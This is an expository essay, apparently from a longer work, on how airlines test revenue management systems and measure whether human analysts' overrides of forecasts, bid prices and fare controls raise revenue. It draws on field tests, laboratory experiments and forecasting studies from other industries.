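An airline can get better evidence by running two methods at once. Western Airlines did this in early 1987 when it tested an automated system that used an early version of Belobaba's method. According to Mak, Belobaba chose a set of flights for the system and compared them with similar flights whose booking limits analysts set from experience. The flights with automated limits consistently had higher revenue and carried more passengers. Belobaba (1989), in *Application of a Probabilistic Decision Model to Airline Seat Inventory Control*, calls the revenue improvement significant, even though the system left out several important parts of the problem.

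This is much more direct evidence than American's $1.4 billion that software works better than manual control. Its main weakness is that the method's inventor picked the flights, and even carefully matched flights can differ in demand.

Comparing the same flights in alternate weeks avoids some of that problem. Mak describes a test at Delta in which Catherine Bohutinsky closed some fare classes early on selected flights every other week and left those flights under normal control in the weeks between. She wanted to know whether customers would pay more when the cheap fares were gone. Some did, especially in the more expensive classes, but not on every flight.

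The Spanish airline Iberia ran a longer test on ten routes. *Proving the performance of a new revenue management system* (Talluri, Castejon and colleagues, 2009) describes how Iberia compared its existing system with a prototype the researchers had built and two systems from outside vendors. Iberia rotated the four systems on the test flights over nine months, switching on Mondays so that fewer round trips would fall under two systems. All four used the same overbooking limits. Analysts worked with the existing system, while the other three ran with almost no human help.

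Each of the four systems ran for only about nine weeks of the nine-month test, too few to average out the differences between weeks. The researchers therefore compared each week with the same week a year earlier. They also compared the test flights with other Iberia flights on the same routes, which used the existing system throughout. The table shows how much revenue per seat rose from the previous year. The prototype is apparently the one the researchers call System 0.

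| System controlling the test flights | Test flights | Other flights, same weeks | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system, with analysts | +16.4% | +14.2% | 2.2 |
| Prototype | +15.4% | +9.4% | 6.0 |
| First vendor's system | +18.3% | +16.5% | 1.8 |
| Second vendor's system | +10.8% | +9.6% | 1.2 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited each of the four systems with raising revenue by more than 10 percent, but revenue rose almost as much on flights outside the test. The first vendor's system had the largest rise, but the prototype was well ahead after adjusting for the change on those other flights.

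The first row gives a rough idea of how reliable these differences are. In the weeks it covers, the existing system controlled both groups of flights, so the difference should have been close to zero. It was 2.2 points, perhaps because of chance or because analysts took more care with flights they knew were in a test. The results therefore don't show that either vendor's system performed differently from the existing one. The prototype's 3.8-point lead over the existing system is more impressive but still uncertain.

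Part of that lead may also have come from Iberia's other flights. If the prototype drew business travelers from another Iberia flight that day, it would have raised the test flight's revenue and lowered the comparison flight's. The other flights did have their smallest rise in the weeks when the prototype was used, but demand may simply have been weaker then. Talluri and colleagues leave the detailed statistical tests to a companion paper.

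An airline needs a very large test to detect a small gain. In the earlier example of Littlewood's rule, chance alone makes revenue vary by about 12 percent from one departure to another. With that much variation, an airline would need about 2,300 flights under each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent gain, but only about 64 for a 6 percent gain. Real tests need more flights, because flights on the same day tend to be busy or quiet together. Bhatia and colleagues are more optimistic, and say an airline can get an answer from a few routes in a fairly small number of days if it finds other routes whose results normally move in the same way. They also say that most airlines have not adopted control groups.

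Stopping a test early can make the gain look larger than it is. Berto, who worked on the system at the Italian railway Trenitalia, reports that the railway widely adopted a new algorithm when a live test was only 61 percent complete, because the early results were good. Adopting it early saved money, but a company that stops a test when the results look good is more likely to stop during a lucky stretch.

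United Airlines tested changes to its demand forecasts in July 2016, when bookings were strong. Bacon quotes United's president, Scott Kirby, on the test in *4 metrics for measuring airline revenue performance*. The airline left the forecasts unchanged in one group of markets, doubled the forecasts for local passengers in a second, and raised the forecasts for both local and connecting passengers by 20 percent in a third. The three groups' results differed by only 0.2 percent.

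Bacon finds this hard to explain, since such large changes should have led the system to hold back many more seats. Local fares may have been too low for the optimizer to favor local passengers, however many were forecast. Gains on some flights may also have canceled out losses on others. Kirby doesn't say whether United assigned the markets at random, which would have been the best protection against differences between the groups.

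An airline could assign whole routes to test groups at random, so that customers who switch between its flights on a route stay in the same group. But it has far fewer routes than flights, so the test would take longer to detect a small gain.

### Separating the analysts' share

The revenue opportunity score measures the result of the limits actually in force, so it combines the effects of analysts' decisions and the software. To separate them, an airline would also have to estimate what the software's limits would have earned if nobody had changed them. Reuters Events' *Why being passive can be unhealthy for revenue management* calls running a system without such changes "passive".

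If the untouched limits would have earned $23,000 on the example flight, the analysts added $500, or 10 of the 70 percentage points. But changing the estimate of discount demand moved the total benefit by $2,000, so an error in that estimate could easily hide the analysts' contribution. To measure that contribution, the airline would also need a record of every limit before an analyst changed it. Even then, the software's forecast would draw on past bookings that the analysts had influenced. Mak suggested in 1992 that researchers could study analysts' effect on revenue by simulating the analysts or by using records of their daily work.

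Live tests can separate the software's contribution from the analysts', but only if they change one thing at a time. Iberia compared its old software and analysts with a new prototype that ran almost without analysts. The prototype may have done better because of its algorithm, or because analysts were hurting the old system's results. To find out, Iberia would have had to run each system with and without analysts. United's test came closer because it kept the same software and changed only the forecasts. However, it made the same change across a whole group of markets, while an analyst would try to pick the markets where the forecast was wrong.

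## What analysts did when one airline replaced its system

To measure what analysts add, we need to know what they change, and revenue figures don't show that. *Revenue management systems as symbiotic analytics systems* (Schütze, Cleophas and Tarafdar, 2020) describes analysts' work at a large network airline that was replacing its revenue management software. The unnamed airline controlled ticket sales for more than 6,000 departures a day and had used revenue management for over 25 years.

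One of the researchers worked at the airline as an analyst for three months, adjusting the controls for one itinerary, and then spent more than a year in the IT department preparing the switch. Another helped train the airline's analysts over four years. The researchers also read user guides and internal presentations, spoke several times with the head of revenue management IT, and interviewed four analysts with 2 to 16 years of experience.

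The old and new systems both used bid prices and fares adjusted to account for customers who buy the cheapest ticket on sale. The old system predicted both how many people would book and how much they would pay in one step, using one set of data. The new one predicted them separately. Managers hoped this would make the adjusted fares less erratic and the system easier to understand.

### Changing what goes into the calculation

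Filing fares, which means entering a price for each fare class between each pair of cities, was one step the airline left mostly to people. Analysts considered competitors' offers, ticket conditions, economic news and how often the airline flew the route, and they worked closely with the local sales staff. If a competitor cut its cheapest fare from $160 to $140, for example, an analyst might match it or keep the $160 fare because the airline had five flights a day and the competitor had one. The software then determined when to sell each fare, and the analyst checked whether sales were as expected.

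A new route has no booking history, so an analyst picked an existing route that seemed likely to sell similarly. The system based its forecasts on that route's sales until the new one had enough of its own. For a first flight to a beach resort, another resort would probably be a better model than a nearby business city.

Analysts could also change the forecast. Some changes were seasonal, such as a higher forecast for every summer. For a trade fair or a school holiday, analysts could just mark the dates or also raise the expected demand. They made lasting changes when something altered the whole market, such as an economic boom or a new competitor.

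Some systems let analysts change how fast the forecast reacts to new bookings. In *Why demand forecasting is a bit like ‘tracking the storm’*, Bacon writes that systems normally give little weight to a sudden burst of bookings. An analyst who knows that the market has changed can make the forecast more responsive, so that three to five strong observations could change it completely. But three to five unusually good days could then have the same effect even if the market hasn't changed.

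The forecasters whom Schütze and colleagues interviewed said it was hard to tell whether a forecast was correct or how the system would react if they changed it. One reason is that the effect of a change depends on who else wants the seats. Bacon explains in *When RM becomes revenue 'mismanagement'* that raising the forecast for one market by 5 percent may not change the limits at all if other passengers on the flight are worth more, but could displace those passengers completely if they are worth less.

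Finally, analysts could exclude abnormal sales records, such as those from a strike or a storm, so that they would not distort later forecasts.

### Changing what comes out of it

Analysts monitored the bid price on each leg and compared the leg's bookings and yield with the previous year's. If a bid price looked wrong, they could multiply it by a factor, add or subtract an amount, or set an upper or lower bound.

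Different ways of overriding a bid price can give the same result one day and very different results later. Suppose the system sets a bid price of $250 and an analyst wants $300. The analyst can multiply the system's price by 1.2, add $50 to it, or set a minimum of $300. If bookings are then poor and the system cuts its price to $100, multiplying gives a bid price of $120 and adding gives $150, but the minimum keeps it at $300. The flight could then leave with many empty seats unless someone remembers to remove the minimum.

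Analysts also changed the adjusted fares, especially around holidays and trade fairs. In the earlier example from Fiig and colleagues, the $400 ticket had an adjusted fare of −$172, so the airline would never sell it, even if the flight was empty. An analyst at the airline in the field study could override this with a conditional rule, such as setting the adjusted fare to $50 if the flight had fewer than 60 bookings two weeks before departure. The $400 ticket would then go on sale whenever the bid price was below $50.

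The system calculated an overbooking limit from expected cancellations, and analysts weighed the extra revenue against the cost of turning passengers away at the gate. If the limit was 103 bookings for 100 seats, an analyst who expected nearly everyone to show up at the start of the school holidays might cut it to 101.

The inventory, the system that holds the seats on sale, was the last place analysts could make changes. They could confirm passengers from the waiting list or limit a fare class on a leg, and they used these controls to favor loyal customers and deal with disruptions. After canceling a morning flight, for example, the airline might close the cheap classes on the afternoon flight to keep seats for stranded passengers. But closing a class on a leg could also turn away valuable connecting passengers.

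Some overrides start with chief executives rather than analysts. Bacon, who worked for airlines for 25 years before becoming a consultant, describes executives who see half-empty planes and demand lower fares. The department opens cheap classes to fill the seats, then closes them again when the executives become unhappy with the yield. Bacon recommends changing the forecasts instead, so that the optimizer can still weigh one group of passengers against another.

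### Who could overrule whom

Under the old system, the airline divided the work between two departments. Forecast analysts filed fares and adjusted forecasts, and control analysts then worked on the results. Under the new system, market analysts were responsible for prices and customers' choices on whole itineraries, while leg analysts were responsible for the number of bookings and the seats on each flight.

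| Task | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Filing fares | Forecast analyst | Market analyst |
| Forecasting how many people will book | Forecast analyst | Leg analyst |
| Forecasting which fares they will choose | Forecast analyst | Market analyst |
| Changing bid prices | Control analyst | Leg analyst |
| Changing adjusted fares | Control analyst | Market analyst |
| Changing overbooking limits | Control analyst | Leg analyst |
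| Opening and closing fare classes | Control analyst | Leg analyst |

Before the switch, control analysts worked on the later steps, so they could overrule anything the forecast analysts had done. But they could not see the forecasts in detail, so they could easily undo a good correction without realizing it.

Suppose a forecast analyst raises a flight's forecast because of a trade fair, which lifts the bid price from $150 to $250. The cheaper fares close and bookings slow. A control analyst sees that bookings are behind the same week last year, when there was no fair, and cuts the bid price back to $150. Early customers then buy the seats that the first analyst was holding for visitors to the fair, even though both analysts made reasonable decisions with the information they had.

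When control analysts noticed that the wrong classes were on sale, they had to ask the forecast analysts to look for the cause. The forecast analysts did not always understand bid prices and adjusted fares, and the interviewees said this communication took a lot of time and was often laborious. One advantage of the old arrangement was that control analysts managed both legs and itineraries, so they could resolve a conflict between the two without consulting anyone.

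After the switch, both groups could see the forecasts and the optimizer's results. A leg analyst who doubted a bid price could check the demand forecast behind it and correct the forecast directly. Forecast analysts who became market analysts could now also change adjusted fares, but leg analysts still had the final say over which classes were on sale.

Leg analysts faced a new problem when a fare class was closed despite empty seats and a low bid price, and they could find nothing wrong with the leg. The cause could be an adjusted fare, which was a market analyst's responsibility. Because a leg serves many itineraries, its analyst might have to ask several market analysts, each of whom also dealt with several leg analysts. Some leg analysts complained that they were responsible for a flight's revenue but could not change the estimate of what its customers would pay.

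The evidence for the new arrangement is weaker than for the old one. The interviewers asked analysts what their future jobs would look like, so the analysts' favorable comments are partly expectations. The researchers did not compare revenue before and after the change, and they say they can't tell which arrangement is better.

Other airlines had similar difficulties. Aviation Strategy's *Who is responsible for revenue?* (2001) describes network planning, pricing, revenue management and sales departments that worked as "silos" and often blamed one another for poor results. Better tools had contributed to this by making each department more specialized. If a flight earned too little, a chief executive could not easily tell whether the fares, the booking limits, the schedule or the sales staff were at fault.

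Many airlines still separate the people who set fares from those who decide how many seats to sell at each fare. United Airlines' *UP from the Abyss* (2022), a presentation on revenue management after the pandemic, shows pricing analysts and revenue management analysts as two groups. American Airlines made the same distinction in a September 2025 job advertisement but expected the two groups to work together. Delta wants to merge them, according to Leff's *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* (2026).

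### Better software, the same number of analysts

The airline in the field study employed as many analysts after the reorganization as before, and they could still override every result the software produced. After the formal interviews, experts told Schütze and colleagues that they expected better software to eventually lead to fewer adjustments. The researchers doubted this, arguing that airlines employ analysts because they assume the software has flaws, and that analysts have become very good at finding those flaws.

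Nobody had counted the adjustments, so no figures supported either view. The number of analysts stayed the same, but that doesn't settle the question, because the switch took no tasks away from them and managers wanted better results and a clearer system rather than a smaller staff. Any fall in adjustments might also take years to appear, since analysts would need time to learn when to trust the new forecasts.

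Even a steady number of adjustments would not show that the software still needed them. An analyst whose job is to find flaws may keep making changes after most of the flaws are gone. The interviewed forecasters said they could hardly monitor the effects of their changes, because they could not know what would have happened otherwise. If a flight sells well after an analyst raises its forecast, the change may have helped, or the flight might have sold well anyway. Without knowing which, an analyst has little reason to stop making changes that don't help.

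The study covers one airline, and its four interviews are too few to show how common these views were even there. The airline had also invested heavily in its software and regarded itself as an industry leader. A smaller airline might have simpler software or too few analysts to divide the work this way. But the researchers point out that other airlines buy similarly designed software, which suggests that they also want their analysts to be able to intervene at every step.

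### How much analysts change at other airlines

In a presentation to investors in November 2016, United Airlines gave a rare figure for how often analysts intervene. It reported that its analysts managed by hand two-thirds of its "managed flights", meaning those on which it had closed at least one fare class at any time. ICF's *Why more airlines need to review their revenue management* quotes United's president, Scott Kirby, as telling the same meeting that "two-thirds of our flights are getting hand-managed". His statement is broader, because the presentation's figure excluded flights on which every fare class stayed open throughout.

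Much of the manual work made up for weaknesses in Orion, the system United had built in 1997. Orion treated demand for each fare as independent of demand for the others. That was mostly true in 1997, but ticket conditions had since become much looser. In United's example, 12 people would buy a $526 ticket if it was the cheapest on sale, but nobody would buy it if a cheaper one was available. It was the cheapest only 15 percent of the time, so Orion forecast demand of 1.8 and kept the cheaper fares open. An analyst who recognized the pattern could close those fares by hand.

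Orion also kept only two years of full data. Christmas fell on a Friday in 2015 and on a Sunday in 2016. It had last fallen on a Sunday in 2011, so the system had no comparable holiday to forecast from, and analysts had to adjust the demand forecast themselves.

The analysts had no practical way to check whether their work improved the forecasts. Orion made nearly 8 million forecasts a day, almost all of them for less than one passenger, and the analysts could not compare these with actual bookings. Even a thousand analysts would each have had nearly 8,000 forecasts to review every day.

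United described these problems to explain why it was replacing parts of the system. It expected improvements in revenue management to add $900 million a year to its earnings by 2020, so it had a reason to emphasize how much manual work the old system needed. It planned to keep using analysts, but wanted them to spend less time compensating for Orion and more time getting the forecasts right. The first stage of the upgrade was to include a way to compare forecasts with bookings.

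United's two-thirds is a share of flights, so it can't be compared directly with the estimate by Deutsche Bahn's experts, reported by Rennie and colleagues, that analysts could reasonably adjust fewer than 1 percent of forecasts. A flight has separate forecasts for many itineraries and fares, and an analyst may change only a few of them during the months it is on sale. Analysts could therefore adjust most flights and still leave more than 99 percent of forecasts alone.

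There are few public figures on how many analysts airlines employ. American Airlines had hundreds in the mid-1980s, but recent evidence comes mostly from job advertisements, which describe the work but don't give the number of analysts. In a 2025 advertisement, American asked for a degree in a subject such as economics or industrial engineering, or equivalent experience, and an interest in optimization and game theory. In another, it offered new analysts a structured training course and a place in either pricing or yield management. United Airlines advertised for a manager to oversee a team of analysts and check that their actions followed the airline's strategy.

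According to a Southwest Airlines job advertisement, *Revenue Management Analyst* (2026), an analyst manages markets that bring in up to $700 million a year, monitors the quality of their forecasts and helps plan for holidays and special events. The salary is between $77,200 and $85,800.

Even if benefits and office costs bring the total cost of employing an analyst to twice that salary, an analyst with the largest group of markets would cover that cost by raising revenue by about 0.025 percent. An airline can hardly measure a gain or loss that small. In the earlier example, it needed about 2,300 flights under each of two systems to have a good chance of detecting a gain of 1 percent. To detect a gain of 0.025 percent, it would need more than 3 million flights under each.

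## Did airline analysts' overrides raise revenue?

The gain from one analyst may be too small to measure, but an airline can test all its analysts together. US Airways did this in an experiment that separated the effects of its revenue management system from those of the analysts using it. Zeni (2003), in *The value of analyst interaction with revenue management systems*, concluded that the analysts raised revenue by up to 3 percent.

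At an airline with $5 billion in annual revenue, a 3 percent gain would be $150 million. The Southwest analyst in the earlier example had to raise revenue by only about 0.025 percent to cover the cost of the job, so even a tenth of the US Airways gain would cover it 12 times over. But the estimate was "up to" 3 percent, so the average gain may have been much lower.

Some later accounts make the result sound far smaller. Rennie and colleagues (2019) describe it as around 3 percent of the additional revenue generated during the study. If a system and its analysts together raised revenue from $100 million to $105 million, 3 percent of the additional revenue would be $150,000, whereas a 3 percent increase in revenue would be about $3 million. Zeni's abstract supports reading the result as a 3 percent increase in revenue.

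Bacon, in *Man vs machine on the battlefield of airline revenue management*, values analysts even more highly, at $20 million to $40 million each per year. Bacon starts from the revenue gain of 5 percent or more that people attribute to a sophisticated system, worth $1 billion to $2 billion a year at the largest airlines, and divides it among 50 analysts because the system could not achieve the gain without them. But the analysts could not set limits for thousands of flights without the system either, so by the same reasoning the whole gain could be credited to the software. Zeni's experiment avoided this problem by trying to isolate the analysts' effect. Bacon also warns that even experienced analysts can intervene too often, and mentions unnamed academic studies in which many interventions made results worse.

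Even a test with and without analysts includes some of their work in both halves, because the software's records still contain their earlier corrections. A short test would attribute the effects of those corrections, good or bad, to the software.

Iberia's live test is less favorable to analysts. With almost no human help, the two vendors' systems did about as well as the old system did with analysts, and the prototype apparently did better. Talluri and colleagues point out that the analysts knew about the test, so the prototype was probably compared with their best work.

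However, the researchers removed Easter and similar events from the results because their dates change each year. An analyst's knowledge is probably most useful in those weeks. The test also covered only point-to-point flights, so it can't show whether analysts help with connecting passengers. Talluri and colleagues still wanted analysts to be able to intervene, since "analysts will know things no system will know".

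### Comparing adjusted flights with the rest

Comparing flights that analysts changed with flights they left alone is not a reliable substitute for an experiment, because analysts choose flights that are unusual in some way. This selection problem can make good analysts seem much better than they are, or make them seem to reduce revenue.

The 100-seat flight with $400 and $160 fares shows how. The software always forecasts that full-fare demand will average 30. An analyst correctly raises the forecast to 36 for a trade fair and cuts it to 24 for a week when many business travelers are on holiday. Discount customers are plentiful throughout.

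| Type of flight | Average revenue with the software's forecast | Average revenue after the analyst's correction | Real gain | Apparent gain over ordinary flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left alone | $21,500 | – | – | – |
| Trade fair | $22,700 | $23,000 | $287 | about $1,400 |
| Business holiday | $19,900 | $20,100 | $255 | about −$1,400 |

The analyst's overrides for the trade fair and the holiday week were both right, and they gained similar amounts. But comparing those flights with ordinary flights makes the gain from the trade fair look five times as large as it was, and makes the gain from the holiday week look like a large loss.

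Comparing a flight with its own recent past can also mislead. Suppose an analyst opens cheaper fares on flights with unusually weak bookings. On some of those flights, bookings were weak only by chance and would have picked up anyway. The analyst often sees an improvement after stepping in and becomes more confident, even if the cheaper fares did nothing.

One solution is to let analysts enter changes as usual and then have a program apply them to a randomly chosen half of the flights. Analysts wanted to change the flights in both groups, so a difference in revenue measures the value of the changes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain as small as the $287 from the trade fair, the airline would need about 950 flights in each group, and more if their results rise and fall together. If each change would have gained $287, withholding 950 of them would cost the airline about $270,000.

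A cruise line avoided the selection problem in another way. *Risk in revenue management* (Param Singh, Analytics magazine, 2011) describes how the cruise line gave all of its dozen analysts the same small sample of future sailings. Each week for several months, the analysts looked at the same data and recommended prices, then recorded what they would charge and why. Only the analyst who normally managed a sailing could change its actual price.

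The analysts sometimes made opposite decisions. When the system recommended a higher price, some wanted to go higher still and others to cut the current price. Singh attributes much of this to different attitudes to risk. Some analysts filled the ship early because they feared empty cabins, while others held out for late customers and sometimes had to sell cheaply at the end. Managers, who had to approve the decisions, preferred high revenue when the sailing was months away and high occupancy when it was close.

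The analysts all had the same information, so their disagreements could not have come from one of them knowing about, say, a local festival. Some of the changes must have been worse than others. But because each sailing had only one real price, the experiment could not show how much the other analysts' choices would have earned.

### Scoring a forecast when demand is hidden

An airline could check the accuracy of analysts' forecasts instead of the revenue from their overrides, but it would need to know how many people wanted to fly. Suppose the software expects 80 requests for a discount fare, an analyst expects 95, and the fare closes after 68 sales. Measured against sales, the software's forecast was 12 too high and the analyst's was 27 too high, even if 95 people asked for the fare. Whenever a fare closes with sales below both forecasts, this comparison favors the lower forecast.

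Estimating the missing demand may not help the analyst either. If the airline estimates it from similar flights in ordinary weeks, it will probably get a figure close to 80, because those weeks had no trade fair. The estimate used to check the software's forecast would then have the same error as the forecast.

Mukhopadhyay, Samaddar and Colville studied this problem in 2007 using revenue and booking data from a US airline. They proposed a way to measure how well adjusted and unadjusted forecasts performed, according to Rennie and colleagues. They found that an airline could earn significantly more if its analysts could reliably improve the forecasts for critical flights.

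The result puts a value on good adjustments, but an airline still has to find out whether its own analysts make them reliably. Cleophas treats this study and Zeni's as evidence that analysts and algorithms together can outperform a fully automated system. Together, the two studies support that claim, but they don't show that a typical override makes money.

*Can demand forecast accuracy be linked to airline revenue?* proposes a measure of forecast error that accounts for which fares were on sale. Suppose a forecast predicts 30 bookings if $400 is the lowest open fare, and 90 if the $160 fare is open too. If the $160 fare was closed, the airline compares actual bookings with the prediction of 30, so it does not have to guess how many people would have bought the cheaper ticket.

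An airline could score an analyst's forecast and the original one this way if it had kept both. But the measure can't test a prediction about a fare that was never open. If an analyst closes the $160 fare on every trade-fair flight, the airline won't learn how many visitors would have paid $160.

### When a better forecast earns nothing

Even a real improvement in forecast accuracy may not raise revenue. Suppose the software expects 50 discount and 20 full-fare passengers on a 100-seat flight, and an analyst correctly changes this to 60 and 25. The airline should accept almost everyone under either forecast because the flight will usually have seats to spare. This is presumably why Mukhopadhyay and colleagues limited their finding to critical flights.

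The effect on revenue also depends on which part of the forecast improves. Suppose true demand is 95 at the discount fare and 30 at full fare, and the software predicts 80 and 30. An analyst changes the prediction to 95 and 36, which cuts the total error from 15 passengers to 6. Littlewood's rule doesn't use the discount forecast, so the airline gains nothing from that correction. Because of the new error in the full-fare forecast, it protects six seats too many and loses $255, yet an airline that rewarded analysts for accuracy would reward this change.

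Errors in the forecast can also offset errors in the optimizer. In the 2019 simulation by Rennie and colleagues, plain EMSRb earned more revenue with a forecast that was too low than with the correct one.

*Can demand forecast accuracy be linked to airline revenue?* proves that, under some mild assumptions, the forecast with the smallest error on the paper's error measure also maximizes revenue, whatever the fare structure and however customers choose. It supports this with simulations of a single flight and of competing airlines in PODS. However, the proof concerns the best possible forecast, and an analyst's change usually corrects some errors while leaving others in place.

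In United's July 2016 test, very large changes to demand forecasts moved the results by only 0.2 percent, which shows that the connection between forecast changes and results can be weak in practice. In United Airlines' *Q3 FY2016 Earnings Call Transcript* (2016), Scott Kirby concluded that United needed a better system. He praised the staff who managed markets by hand, but said that people could not do this as well as a robust system with millions of data points. The test does not establish that a better system would outperform analysts, because it did not compare their choices with such a system's.

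Bacon suggests looking at the steps between the forecast and the revenue. An airline can check which fare classes the system closed after an analyst changed a forecast, and whether customers then paid more or the seats stayed empty. If an analyst doubles a forecast and no fare class closes any earlier, the change can't have affected revenue. This check is much cheaper than a trial on hundreds of flights, but it can only rule out an effect.

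### How people allocate seats in experiments

Researchers avoid hidden demand in the laboratory, where they create the customers and can calculate the best decision. In *Decision Biases in Revenue Management*, Bearden, Murphy and Rapoport (2008) ran three experiments in which participants with money at stake had a fixed number of units to sell before a deadline. Customers arrived one at a time, and participants decided whether to accept each offer.

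Suppose a seller has five customers left, including the one now asking, and each will offer an amount between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. The table shows the lowest offer the seller should accept from the current customer.

| Seats left | Lowest offer to accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | $74 |
| 2 | $58 |
| 3 | $42 |
| 4 | $26 |

A seller with one seat can wait for a high offer, but with four seats, refusing even one customer means the flight will leave full only if all the others buy.

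Bearden and colleagues found that the participants' decisions took the same form as the best policy, but the participants did not adjust their demands enough to the number of units left. They asked for too much when they had many units and too little when they had few, and they lost significant revenue as a result. In the example, a seller with this bias might hold out for $35 with four seats left and accept $65 for the last one.

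Bendoly (2011) used a similar task with a real decision support system and measured participants' stress through physical signs. According to Cleophas's summary, stress and mistakes increased when participants had several tasks at once or had a lot left to sell near the deadline. In a similar experiment with hotel employees, Bendoly (2013) found that the level of feedback affected the revenue they earned.

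Other experiments ask people to divide seats between two fares before sales begin, which is the problem Littlewood's rule solves. *Revenue management vs. newsvendor decisions* (Kocabiyikoglu, Gogus and Gonul, 2015) compared this task with a shopkeeper's decision about how much stock to order before knowing demand. The two problems can be mathematically equivalent, but participants chose consistently higher numbers in the airline version. Their choices differed significantly from the best answer in both versions, though they correctly held back more seats when demand was more variable.

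How an airline frames the decision also matters. On a 100-seat aircraft, protecting 32 seats for full-fare customers is the same as limiting discount sales to 68. But in *The impact of decision types on revenue management decisions*, a later experiment by Kocabiyikoglu and colleagues, people protected more seats when asked to set that number than when asked to set the discount limit. The researchers suggest that people value revenue from the two groups of customers differently.

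Cesaret and Katok (2025) found that timing had a similar effect. Participants protected more seats when they made one decision in advance than when they decided as customers arrived, although the best number was the same in both cases. Participants allocated seats poorly and lost revenue. An analyst who sets a limit months ahead might therefore choose a different one from a colleague who watches each booking come in, even if both have the same forecast.

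Most of these experiments keep demand steady, whereas airline customers tend to pay more as departure approaches. Participants did worse when Cleophas let customers' willingness to pay change over time, but changing how often customers arrived had no significant effect. Participants improved with practice when demand was changing, but they still tended to set prices close to what they expected the average customer to pay, without allowing enough for the value of waiting.

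Cleophas also compared the participants with simple rules, including one that airline experts had suggested. Under that rule, the airline sells a minimum number of seats to whoever asks first and only then becomes selective. This protects against a half-empty flight, but the airline may sell seats early that later customers would have paid more for. The pessimists at the cruise line did much the same by filling ships early.

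Airline analysts have more training than most participants in the experiments, and they mainly correct software, often using information it lacks. The experiments rarely test that kind of knowledge, so they are better evidence against letting people work out booking limits themselves than against letting them correct a forecast.

The effects of workload and wording are more likely to carry over to analysts, since they handle many flights at once and have to enter their changes in a particular form. Practice may help analysts less than it helped the participants, because people in an experiment can play the same market again and see how much they earn, while an analyst can sell each flight only once.

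### Why airlines publish so few tests

No follow-up to the US Airways experiment appears to have been published. Later field tests have examined other parts of revenue management. *Managing Airfares Under Competition* (2023), for example, describes an airline experiment on pricing policy, prompted by concern that existing methods ignored quality differences between competing airlines.

Air Canada was testing a new forecasting algorithm when Covid-19 struck. According to *Assessing the Impact* (2021), the pandemic changed the airline's revenue and flights so much that the researchers could not tell how much the algorithm had earned. They could report only the simulated test they had prepared beforehand, with a planned trial period of six months. A similar disruption could spoil a test of analysts' work, which would probably also need months of ordinary sales.

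Talluri and colleagues believe, based on conversations in the industry, that a number of airlines have run trials like Iberia's without publishing them. Airlines may keep the results private to avoid showing competitors which analyst changes were most profitable, or to avoid telling investors and the analysts themselves that the changes added nothing.

Many airlines may not know whether overrides raise revenue. Bacon writes that most adjust forecasts for whole markets in response to recent bookings, without testing the changes on part of the network or reviewing the results in a disciplined way. When Iberia ran a trial of a prototype, the biggest organizational challenge was to stop analysts from interfering with the flights it controlled. The analysts' own group chose the test markets, and Talluri and colleagues suspected that it slightly favored poorly performing ones, because nobody wanted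 to risk a route that was doing well.

An airline may be unable to do even a simple review of past decisions. Bacon, in *How to forecast more accurately*, notes that when an analyst changes a forecast, the new number often replaces the old one in the system. If the software predicted 30 passengers, the analyst entered 36 and 34 turned up, the airline may have a record of only the 36 and the 34. Without the 30, it can't tell that the analyst's change made the forecast more accurate.

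## Do people improve automated forecasts in other industries?

Some manufacturers and retailers keep both the software's original forecast and their staff's revised version, so they can compare the two with what customers later bought. Their records give a much fuller picture of what happens when people can change a software forecast.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, 2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. At each company, software predicted sales of every product from past sales. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales then met to decide which predictions to change, often because of a promotion, a price change or the weather.

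At the three manufacturers, the changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts worse. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to improve it than raising it. The table shows errors as a percentage of actual sales and comes from an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006).

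| Forecasts that staff changed | Median error, software | Median error, after change | Average error, software | Average error, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

When the manufacturers raised forecasts, the median error fell, but the average error rose because a few forecasts got much worse.

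Part of the gap between raising and lowering forecasts arises because percentage error is measured against actual sales. If a company forecasts 150 sales and makes 50, the error is 200 percent, but if it forecasts 50 and makes 150, the error is 67 percent. Raising a forecast therefore risks a much bigger percentage error. But the manufacturers' staff were also worse at judging when to raise a forecast than when to lower one. Among smaller changes, they picked the right direction 55 percent of the time when raising a forecast and 63 percent when lowering it. For larger changes, the figures were 74 and 79 percent.

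*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the retailer's forecasters often entered the amount of stock needed to avoid running out, rather than the sales they expected. If the software forecast 500 sales, they might enter 550. This is why the retailer's results look very poor. An airline analyst who raises a full-fare forecast to be safe makes a similar mistake, because the optimizer already allows for uncertain demand when it decides how many seats to protect.

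*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) later pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. People's changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Raising forecasts was again more likely to reduce accuracy, while lowering them usually improved it, particularly when the change was large.

### Overrides and profit

A few field experiments have directly measured how human overrides affect profit. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes one at a US retailer of car parts. The retailer's software recommended removing slow-selling products from particular stores, based on local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history. The merchants who chose the stock rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer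 followed the merchants' decisions in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. But they raised it by more than 23 percent for products new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). New products had little effect on the total because most car parts were well established or in decline.

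The merchants in that experiment overruled a decision, but in a later one, merchants at a car-parts chain changed the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate how much to stock. This is the closest parallel to an airline's forecast adjustments. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that the changes raised profitability by 4.92 percent on average compared with leaving the forecast unchanged.

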